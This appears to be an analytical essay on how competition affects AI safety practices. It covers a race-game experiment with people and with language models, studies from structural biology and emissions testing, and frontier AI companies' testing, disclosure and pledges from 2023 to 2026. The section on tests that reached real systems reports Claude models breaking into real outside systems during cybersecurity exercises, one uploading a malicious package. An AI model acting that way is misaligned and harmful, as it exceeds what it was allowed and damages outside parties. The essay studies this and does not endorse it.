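*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people who played the two-company game from the first section online. An unsafe choice gained a company half a step and earned it more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of stopping after each, and the company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Only the winner then risked losing everything. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on its group, if it had made only unsafe choices, and proportionally lower if it had made fewer.

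The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that people did not behave as the original model had predicted.

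The table compares people's choices from the second round on with the predictions that *Humans Are More Diverse* reports for an imitation model at its main settings. The model is similar to the one by Han and colleagues.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% |

People made far fewer unsafe choices than predicted at the two lower risk levels and far more at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han got a closer fit by assuming that players only weakly favour successful strategies and often try a random one. These assumptions mostly amount to adding noise.

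The prize rule may explain why it mattered so little whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays safe, a single unsafe choice puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, that choice carries a 7 percent risk of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 points to 103. With a maximum of 90 percent, the risk is 10 percent and the expected payoff is 99, so the incentive to make one unsafe choice is almost the same in both groups.

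The 8-point difference between the 10 percent group and the others is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but risk may not have caused it. The groups played at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of risk was no longer significant.

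### What went with unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in an exploratory analysis. The clearest was that participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For someone who would otherwise have chosen unsafe half the time, this raises the rate to about 65 percent.

Some of this link may come from a few pairs being hasty throughout, which would make each player's choices resemble the other's earlier ones even if neither was reacting to the other. In a model that gives each pair its own general tendency, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and is only borderline significant (p = 0.057). The researchers warn against reading these associations as cause and effect.

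The experiment gives only limited support to the theory that players who fall behind take more risks, and less than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead was associated with less unsafe play (−0.296, p = 0.048), but this effect is not significant without a control for the participant's first choice (−0.238, p = 0.113). The estimates also imply that a participant who had just made an unsafe choice was slightly more likely to make another if ahead. In a simpler analysis where the lead has the same effect in all situations, that effect is not clearly different from zero (0.065, standard error 0.067).

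In races where rivals can respond to each other, the tendency to follow an opponent could spread restraint, but it could also mean that one hasty developer prompts others to rush. A larger field has more developers that might start this. Participants also saw all of their opponent's past choices, progress and accumulated risk, so they faced none of the delays and secrecy that real developers do.

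The experiment kept the number of players fixed, so it doesn't test whether adding developers raises the risk. It also leaves out shared harm. Fernández Domingos and Han mention earlier experiments on contests that are more relevant to the number of competitors. People in those experiments often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner took most of the reward. A newcomer lowers everyone's chance of winning, so these results favour the view that people take more risks when they have more competitors, but the researchers add that the effect depends on the details of the contest.

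### Language models with three, four and five companies

*Humans Are More Diverse* has language models play the game, with copies of the same model running the rival companies. Over the first five rounds of two-company races, the models chose the unsafe option at widely different rates: 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models. People averaged 56 percent.

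Even a model that matched the human average did not play as people did. The researchers grouped the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but nearly all the sequences from the two Claude models fell into two, both of which began with a round in which both companies were safe. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the lowest level of risk and almost never at the highest, whereas the level of risk made little difference to people's choices. The opponent's last choice was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, but a very poor predictor of what GPT-5-nano would do.

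The larger races, 180 in all, used only the two small OpenAI models. The two-company figures below come from separate runs that were not matched to the larger races.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (separate runs) | 14% | 55% |
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily hastier as the number of companies rose from three to five. GPT-5-nano's rate rose with the fourth company and fell slightly with the fifth, while GPT-5.4-nano's barely changed. The biggest difference in the table is GPT-5.4-nano's jump from two companies to three, but without matched runs, nobody can tell whether the third company caused it.

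The researchers say they cannot isolate the effect of group size. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies, and larger races also had longer instructions and different payoffs. When every company plays safe, each earns 1 point per round in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five. The longer instructions are a flaw in the test, but competition itself shrinks each company's share of the market, so it isn't obvious that a fair test should remove that difference.

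The total number of unsafe choices can still grow as companies are added. At GPT-5-nano's rates, if the companies chose independently, at least one of three would make an unsafe choice in 41 percent of rounds, and at least one of five in 71 percent. That would matter if every company's unsafe choices could do damage, not only the winner's.

Language models' choices also depend heavily on how researchers describe the game. Switching a line in the instructions about the executive's attitude to risk from the most cautious version to the boldest changed the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relationship with unsafe play. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Among these experiments,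 only the larger races directly test the effect of the number of competitors, but these limits make them weak evidence of how human executives would behave.

### Races to publish protein structures

The best evidence that competition lowers quality in a real race comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied 20,434 structures from a public database, which records when researchers did the work and includes objective quality scores for each structure. Scientists can usually make a structure more accurate by spending longer on it, but they risk losing the credit to another team.

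Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential by predicting how often other researchers would cite the structure, using only facts that scientists knew before they started. They used this as a proxy for the competition each scientist expected, which they could not observe. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 60 percent more likely to end up in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential projects over two months faster, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

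Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein used a comparison group of federally funded scientists whose job was to cover a wide variety of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. Only about 20 percent of this group's structures appeared in journals, compared with more than 80 percent of the others. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality in this group should have fallen just as much with rising potential, but it fell by less.

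Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with similar ones from other species, because the medical value of human proteins attracts more teams. Finally, they ran a survey in which they told some scientists that another team was probably working on the same project and told others that this was unlikely. The results all point the same way:

| Comparison | Difference in time | Difference in quality |
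|---|---|---|
| High and low potential | Over 2 months faster | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, beyond the pattern in the federally funded groups | Over 4 months faster | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human proteins and others | About 2 months faster | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey, rival likely and unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower on an index of checks |

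The survey is the cleanest comparison because Hill and Stein randomly assigned the two versions, but it measures only what people say they would do. The 309 structural biologists who answered were about a tenth of those invited, and they may have been reluctant to admit they would skip checks. Competition greatly reduced the time they expected to spend but only slightly reduced the checks they expected to do. The reduction was 5 to 10 percent for the more demanding checks, such as repeating the main experiment. In a wider survey of 8,237 scientists, competition also shortened the expected time in every field and usually reduced the checks.

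These results concern the effect of having any rival. They fit models in which adding a second developer does the most harm, but they don't show the effect of adding a fourth or fifth.

The case resembles frontier AI in that it rewards being first, though the reward in science is fairly modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Winners got more attention, but not all of it. Competition still reduced quality, so AI developers can start to cut corners even in a race without a decisive winner.

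Quality also suffered even though experts could see it. The database publishes scores for every structure, but scientists still gained by rushing because the credit went mainly to whoever was first. Proposals that rely on publishing AI safety scores could run into the same problem. Scores let customers reward careful developers, but they change little if customers mostly want the newest model.

Much of the burden of rushed work fell on other people. Drug designers need accurate structures, but about 35 percent of the structures from scientists outside the federally funded groups missed a common threshold for resolution. Later teams made up about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the experiment from the beginning. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. AI companies can often fix a faulty product in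 a similar way, at some extra cost, but nobody could do so after a catastrophe.

### Inspectors who let cars pass

Customers may also prefer the less careful firm. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

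Unlike the protein study, this one compares firms with different numbers of rivals. It is observational, so areas with many facilities could differ in other ways, but inspectors lose customers after a failed test, which supports the explanation that competition causes leniency. In the last section's illustration, the inspectors' case would correspond to a negative reward for safety, so adding rivals would always increase haste.

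Drivers know exactly what they are buying. They want to pass the emissions test, and other people breathe the exhaust. An AI user who wants help with a prohibited request and a business that finds a model's safeguards annoying are in the same position. If several developers offer equally good models, these customers can move to the most permissive one. But most users never make dangerous requests, so a developer loses business mainly when its safeguards also block harmless ones. Competition therefore gives developers a reason to make safeguards more precise as well as a reason to weaken them.

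Bennett and colleagues argue that the problem is worse where firms can't compete freely on price, because leniency is then one of the few things they can offer. AI companies can cut their prices, which may weaken the pressure to be lenient.

The inspectors may resemble AI companies' auditors more than the companies themselves. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can switch to another after a bad report, just as a driver can switch inspectors. More auditors would then make approval easier to get, unless somebody else chose the auditor or penalised it for missing problems.

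### Safer workplaces under competition

*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that competition deters corporate wrongdoing. Firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety, had lower injury rates, and were more likely to link executives' pay to social and environmental goals. Firms that broke the rules did worse in the market afterward, but only where they faced competition.

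That last result fits the argument that customers can punish a firm only if they can switch to another. Workplace injuries also cost the firm money, since an injured employee stops working and may claim compensation, whereas the harm from vehicle exhaust costs the inspector nothing.

Some AI failures drive away the developer's customers, while others mainly hurt outsiders. Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable while weakening the precautions that protect everyone else. If everyday failures became rarer in a crowded industry, that would be poor evidence that the risk of catastrophe was also falling.

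## Where AI companies cut corners, 2023 to 2026

The conduct of frontier companies since 2023 offers a rough check on three predictions from the models. Developers should take fewer precautions as they face more rivals or as the gap between them narrows, those behind should cut more corners than those in front, and each company should adjust its rules in response to what its rivals do. Checking the first prediction requires counting the rivals, and the count depends heavily on how close to the frontier a company must be to be included.

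### How many developers were at the frontier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. For each date, the table shows how many developers' best released models were within 5, 7 or 10 points of the leader's. The last column shows how many at least matched the top score of six months earlier.

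| Date | Leader and score | Within 5 points | Within 7 points | Within 10 points | Within six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | OpenAI, 126 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 30 June 2024 | Anthropic, 130 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 31 December 2024 | OpenAI, 143 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 30 June 2025 | OpenAI, 148 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 31 December 2025 | OpenAI, 155 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 13 August 2026 | Anthropic, 162 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

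No column rises steadily. In mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba were all within five points of the top. OpenAI then released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by the end of the year no rival was within seven points of it. By then six developers could match the best model from June, but the frontier had moved well beyond that level.

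Small differences in the scores also change the count. At the end of 2023, at the end of 2025 and in August 2026, one developer missed the five-point cutoff by less than 0.2 points, while the margin of error on the top score in August 2026 was about three points either way. A five-point gap also now represents four months of progress, down from ten in 2023, because the frontier rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by about 14 a year since.

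The wider counts include several Chinese developers. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The true gap may be larger for some of them, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

A different index shows a more dramatic increase in crowding. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that the number of labs with a model scoring above 50 on its own scale rose from two to six between early June and mid-July 2026. A fixed threshold exaggerates crowding because every lab eventually passes it, even if the leader is pulling away. In this case, though, the leader's margin fell from four points to one. Anthropic and OpenAI still held the top two places in July, and again in November.

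GPT-4 was the leading AI model for about a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. The median time in the lead since February 2024 is about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In Epoch AI's data, 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and August 2026. Nine of them took it from another company's model, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have ever held it.

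The evidence that leads have shortened is much stronger than the evidence that more developers are at the frontier. This matters when comparing the record with the game-theoretic models, because a company can face a much closer race in 2026 than in 2023 without having many more rivals who could beat it.

### Less time for testing

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, when nobody else had a comparable model. On February 7, before that release, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that ran on an early version of GPT-4. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions.

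Microsoft said that very long conversations confused the model, and that it could only improve a product like this by letting people use it. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

The most conspicuous rushed launch of the period, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, is hard to explain by the number of frontier developers, because OpenAI and Microsoft had no rivals at the frontier at the time. Microsoft was far behind Google in search and wanted some of its business. It looks more like the laggard that gambles in *Safety Not Guaranteed* than like a developer in a crowded race, although the chatbot's rudeness did little harm and Microsoft could fix it quickly.

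By May 2024, several companies were competing to build the most advanced models. OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

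In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had similarly cut the time for testing its models. Staff and outside testers had once had months to examine a model but now had days in some cases, and people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. It released the model in question, o3, on April 16. Google had taken the lead on Epoch AI's index about two weeks earlier, and o3 regained it for OpenAI.

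These reports fit the prediction about rivals drawing level. OpenAI tested for months when it was alone, for a week when three rivals were within five points, and sometimes for days when it had just lost the lead.

However, the fall in testing time overstates the fall in care. GPT-4 was a large step beyond anything OpenAI had released before. GPT-4o scored only about one point more than the model it replaced, so much of what OpenAI had learned about the earlier model probably still applied, though the new voice features needed new tests. This reasoning applies less to o3, which scored more than four points above its predecessor. Automated tests could explain part of the fall in testing time, but not if a company saves time by dropping slow work, such as having a human expert try to get dangerous help from the model.

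Frequent releases also make slow tests less useful. OpenAI released six versions of its main model between August 2025 and April 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, an average of 52 days apart. A six-month study begun at one release would have finished about three releases later. When Anthropic (2026) ran a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help people with dangerous biology, it noted that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

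Google took the lead with Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. About two weeks later, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI staff, as The Wall Street Journal and others reported, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. This is good evidence that a rival's progress changes a company's priorities, but it is not evidence that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 less than it had planned.

### Late and missing reports

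AI companies usually publish a safety report, called a model card or system card, with each important model. Outsiders can check whether a report exists, so the evidence about publication is stronger than the evidence about testing time.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. About three weeks later it published a short model card, which critics said contained little detail. Google said the first release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it had always meant to publish a report when the model became generally available. Millions of people could already use the experimental version. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

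xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 and published its model card on August 20. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but in the meantime nobody outside could see the results.

OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. That seems fair, since it scored about five points below o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

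These two late reports came from companies at or near the lead. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on Epoch AI's index, and Grok 4 came within a point of the lead, closer than any other xAI model in the data. A company about to draw level or move ahead has the most to gain from releasing a few weeks early, so these cases fit what Armstrong and colleagues predict for a tight race better than the idea that companies far behind cut the most corners. Two cases can't settle the matter, though, and xAI had also been slow to publish about its weaker models.

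A company can publish a safety report late without having skipped any tests. The delay harms outsiders, who can't check the company's judgment while people are using the model. Rivalry can also keep evidence out of a report. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the website Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

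### Rules that refer to rivals

Some companies have said in writing that they adjust their rules to their rivals' conduct, so the evidence for this prediction does not depend on timing.

In April 2025, the day before it released o3, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. One clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

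The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous capability protects nobody if it is already freely available elsewhere. This is true of some dangers. For example, if a rival's model will already explain how to make a particular poison, a second model that explains it adds little risk. The argument is weak when each system is a separate source of danger, for instance if models might act against their developers' wishes.

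The clause also becomes more likely to apply as the number of rivals grows, since one careless rival is enough. If each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 10 percent with one rival, 34 percent with four and 52 percent with seven. Extra developers can therefore weaken safeguards in a way that none of the main models includes.

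In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). The current policy's text and changelog show how Anthropic loosened the policy in stages and what reason it gave each time.

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Up to six months between full assessments, not three | Frequent tests were crowding out thorough ones |
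| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | Capabilities don't come in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft matters less for the dangers in question |
| February 2026 | No more commitment to pause whatever rivals do | One company's pause could leave careless rivals setting the pace |
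| July 2026 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not to all with regular clearance | Some material is too sensitive for a fast-growing staff |

Anthropic cited rivals as a reason only for the February 2026 change. It may be describing the other changes accurately, though the timing of the May 2025 change looks convenient. That change came eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, in the month when Anthropic first put the stricter standard into effect. Not every revision loosened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an independent trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside reviews, and since July Anthropic has had to disclose when it redacts a public risk report.

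Anthropic attributed the February change only partly to competition. Its announcement gave three reasons. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found the highest standard of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

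The company emphasized competition more in its comments to the press. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

The index scores fit that explanation. When Anthropic made the pledge in September 2023, it trailed OpenAI by about five points, most of a year's progress at the time. When it dropped the pledge, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within two points of one another. Anthropic would have lost its place among the companies behind OpenAI if it had paused in 2023, but by 2026 it could have lost a share of the lead.

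But the pledge was also easy to make in 2023 because no model was close to the thresholds that would have triggered a pause. Even a company with no competitors might have found the promise harder to keep as its models approached those thresholds, especially if its revenue depended on the next release.

The commitments that replaced the pledge are hard to trigger. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model to make it safe if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In August 2026 its lead on Epoch AI's index was 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. It also promises to match its competitors' protections, but only if all of them are careful. Neither commitment therefore applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. In the game-theoretic models, companies cut the most corners under those conditions.

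Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. One of its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) said the findings suggested that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

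A safety rule that depends on what rivals do can still be a good one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a safe pace because each will speed up if the other does. This works when a firm also slows down in response to a rival's restraint, so the rule needs conditions that a real rival could meet and that others could see it meeting. The companies' written conditions for relaxing their safety rules are much more usable than their conditions for stopping.

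### Leaders and laggards

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Twice a year it asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers looked at evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators, including tests, safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and openness. The table shows each company's score and its distance from the top of Epoch AI's index on the same date.

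| Company | Points behind the leader | Safety score, out of 4.3 | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.0 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 0 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 7.1 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 9.2 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 10.9 | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 8.2 | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 9.6 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 12.5 | 0.47 | F | No |
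| Mistral | 19.2 | 0.33 | F | No |

The order is nearly the same in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.9 (1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship). On its face, this strongly supports the idea that laggards take fewer precautions.

I would heavily discount the link between trailing the frontier and scoring low on safety. The institute can grade only what it can see. The five companies that answered its survey have the five highest scores, and answering is itself one of the indicators. The leaders also have more money for safety staff and outside audits. A company with a weaker model may need fewer precautions, so a low score for Mistral, which is 19 points behind, doesn't mean that its models are more dangerous than OpenAI's. Meta scored twice as high as xAI even though they were almost equally far behind, so distance from the frontier doesn't explain the difference between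 them.

Changes over time support a different conclusion from the simple ranking. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta had gone from about 20 points behind the leader to 9, and its grade had risen from D to D+. xAI had slipped from 6 points behind to nearly 10, and its grade had fallen from D to F. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions. By this measure, Meta became more careful as it caught up and xAI less careful as it fell behind, which fits the laggard theory better than the theory that a close race makes companies hurry. But these are only two companies, and Meta was also responding to new laws.

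By July, four companies' grades had fallen, one had risen and three had stayed the same. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the December edition had described the top performers as widening their lead over the rest. The decline might reflect a closer race. It might also reflect two new indicators, on major incidents and military use, that gave reviewers new reasons to mark companies down.

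The leaders and the laggards also fail in different ways. All four companies that retreated from pledges to pause are in the top half of the table. DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework, so they had little to retreat from. The leaders therefore look worst on a count of broken promises, but not on a count of missing precautions, where the laggards do.

### Tests that reached real systems

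In 2026 several companies failed to contain their own safety tests. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real, and it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

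These were lapses in precaution, because somebody should have checked that the test environment was sealed before letting a model attack things inside it. But nobody has shown that competition caused them. A rushed team is more likely to skip such a check, but so is a team doing something unfamiliar with a model more capable than any it has handled before. Either explanation is compatible with three rivals making similar mistakes within months.

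The incidents are also a poor basis for comparing companies, because a company will discover an accident of this kind only if it runs demanding cybersecurity tests and investigates its logs. To use these cases as evidence about racing, we would need to know whether teams had asked for more time and been refused, or whether failures were more common in tests run close to a release date.

### Why timing can't show the cause

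Most of the evidence above shows a company testing less, publishing late or loosening a rule after a rival drew closer. But almost everything else changed as well, so it is hard to tell how much of this the rival caused.

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a company little known outside the industry, released R1, a reasoning model within three points of the frontier. Its release is a good place to look for whether a newcomer makes existing developers less careful. The report of OpenAI's shortened testing and the company's clause about rivals' safeguards both followed three months later. But Donald Trump took office the same day R1 was released and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, so any comparison of companies before and after R1 also spans that change in federal policy.

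Laws, meanwhile, have pushed companies to disclose more. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and the Future of Life Institute observed that companies were publishing fuller ones as American and European deadlines approached. A company could therefore be testing less because of rivals while publishing more because of lawmakers, and someone who read only its documents would think its safety practices had improved.

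Better models need more precautions, so a company that makes the same effort as before can still be cutting corners. But better models also help with the testing, so a company can test more in fewer days. Without knowing what a company tested, it is hard to tell whether a shorter testing period reflects cut corners or greater efficiency.

OpenAI appears in most of the reports about rushed testing. It was ahead of its competitors for most of the period, and it also had many former employees willing to talk and many journalists who wanted to hear from them. A more secretive company could have tested less without anyone reporting it.

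Companies' own explanations help only a little. A company that blames its rivals for a weaker commitment knows its reasons best, but it also has the most obvious motive to misstate them, since blaming competitors sounds better than admitting that the promise became too burdensome. The written clauses are stronger evidence because they bind the company to a particular reason in advance. But they show only that a company wants permission to respond to rivals, not how often it would use it.

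Hill and Stein could separate the effect of competition in structural biology from the factors that accompany it because they had thousands of projects and a group of scientists who cared less about being first. Frontier AI has perhaps ten companies and no such group. The nearest substitute would be internal schedules from several developers, showing how many days and people they had assigned to testing a model before a rival's surprise release and how many they actually used afterwards. Companies have these records, but none has published them so far.

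## Where AI companies held back, 2023 to 2026

The same companies have also paid for outside tests, restricted products they could have sold and kept dangerous findings secret. In the simplest model, a developer that takes any precaution loses the race, so none of this should happen. Richer models allow for much of it. In the no-information race of Armstrong and colleagues, developers take full precautions if there are few of them and they don't much mind losing. A company can also run every test and still race by moving fast, as in the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh. It therefore matters what the company held back in each case, and whether it had a choice.

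| Restraint | When | Who required it | What it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish safety frameworks | From September 2023 | Nobody at first; California since January 2026 | Releases of models that cross a danger threshold |
| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models | Summer 2025 | Nobody | Nothing |
| Anthropic limits its Mythos models to vetted organisations | 2026 | Nobody | Some sales |
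| Anthropic withdraws its two most advanced models | June 2026 | The Commerce Department | Sales, for 19 days |
| OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6 | 2026 | The government, by request | Sales |
| OpenAI pauses training after a security breach | July 2026 | Nobody | Research |
| Anthropic gives outside evaluators permanent access | September 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |
| Six companies promise audits | September 2026 | Nobody, though the White House arranged it | Nothing directly |
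| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for AI research | November 2026 | Nobody | Research, slightly |
| Anthropic and OpenAI withhold code-breaking methods | December 2026 | Nobody | Publication |

Only OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's 14-day wait held back capability research. The other measures affected what a company released or told outsiders, and its researchers could work as fast as before.

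### Frameworks and joint tests

A safety framework constrains a developer only once a model approaches one of its thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model needed them. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, though it had no firm evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. A company that cared only about speed would have waited for proof before adding safeguards. But both companies had the safeguards ready, so neither framework stopped a release.

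According to the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI invoked its framework's "critical" threshold for a new model, Astra, in August 2026. In 2025 OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" at that level until it had strong safeguards. It locked the model down and added precautions, but Altman still planned to release it soon. People outside the company were using GPT-6 Astra by the autumn, so the framework delayed the model by a few months at most.

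In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and got more wrong. Each company let a competitor publish unflattering results about its models, which would be surprising if they were competing only for customers.

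Neither company gave up much in the exercise, however. The models were already on sale, so a bad result couldn't stop their release, whereas a shared test result can stop a release in the game-theoretic model by Choi and colleagues. The tests also didn't reveal how fast either company was moving.

### Withheld models and methods

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement. Vetting customers loses the company some sales, but far fewer than not selling the model at all. It also makes criminals less likely to use its products in an attack, which could bring lawsuits and new regulation. Vetting therefore fits the selfish reasons for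 care that Askell and colleagues describe. It doesn't slow the race, because Anthropic's own researchers can use the model without applying.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both companies also moved up their own switch to newer cryptography. Publishing first would have brought a good deal of prestige, but it would also have exposed the publisher's own systems and those of its customers. Even a selfish developer holds back when the harm is shared like this and the private gain is small.

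Such secrets are harder to keep when more developers can discover them. If each developer that finds the weaknesses has an independent 5 percent chance of revealing them within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10 percent with two developers and 26 percent with six.

### Requests, orders and laws

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. A request is hard to refuse when a company knows the government can pull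 its products, so we can infer little from the GPT-5.6 release about what OpenAI would have done on its own.

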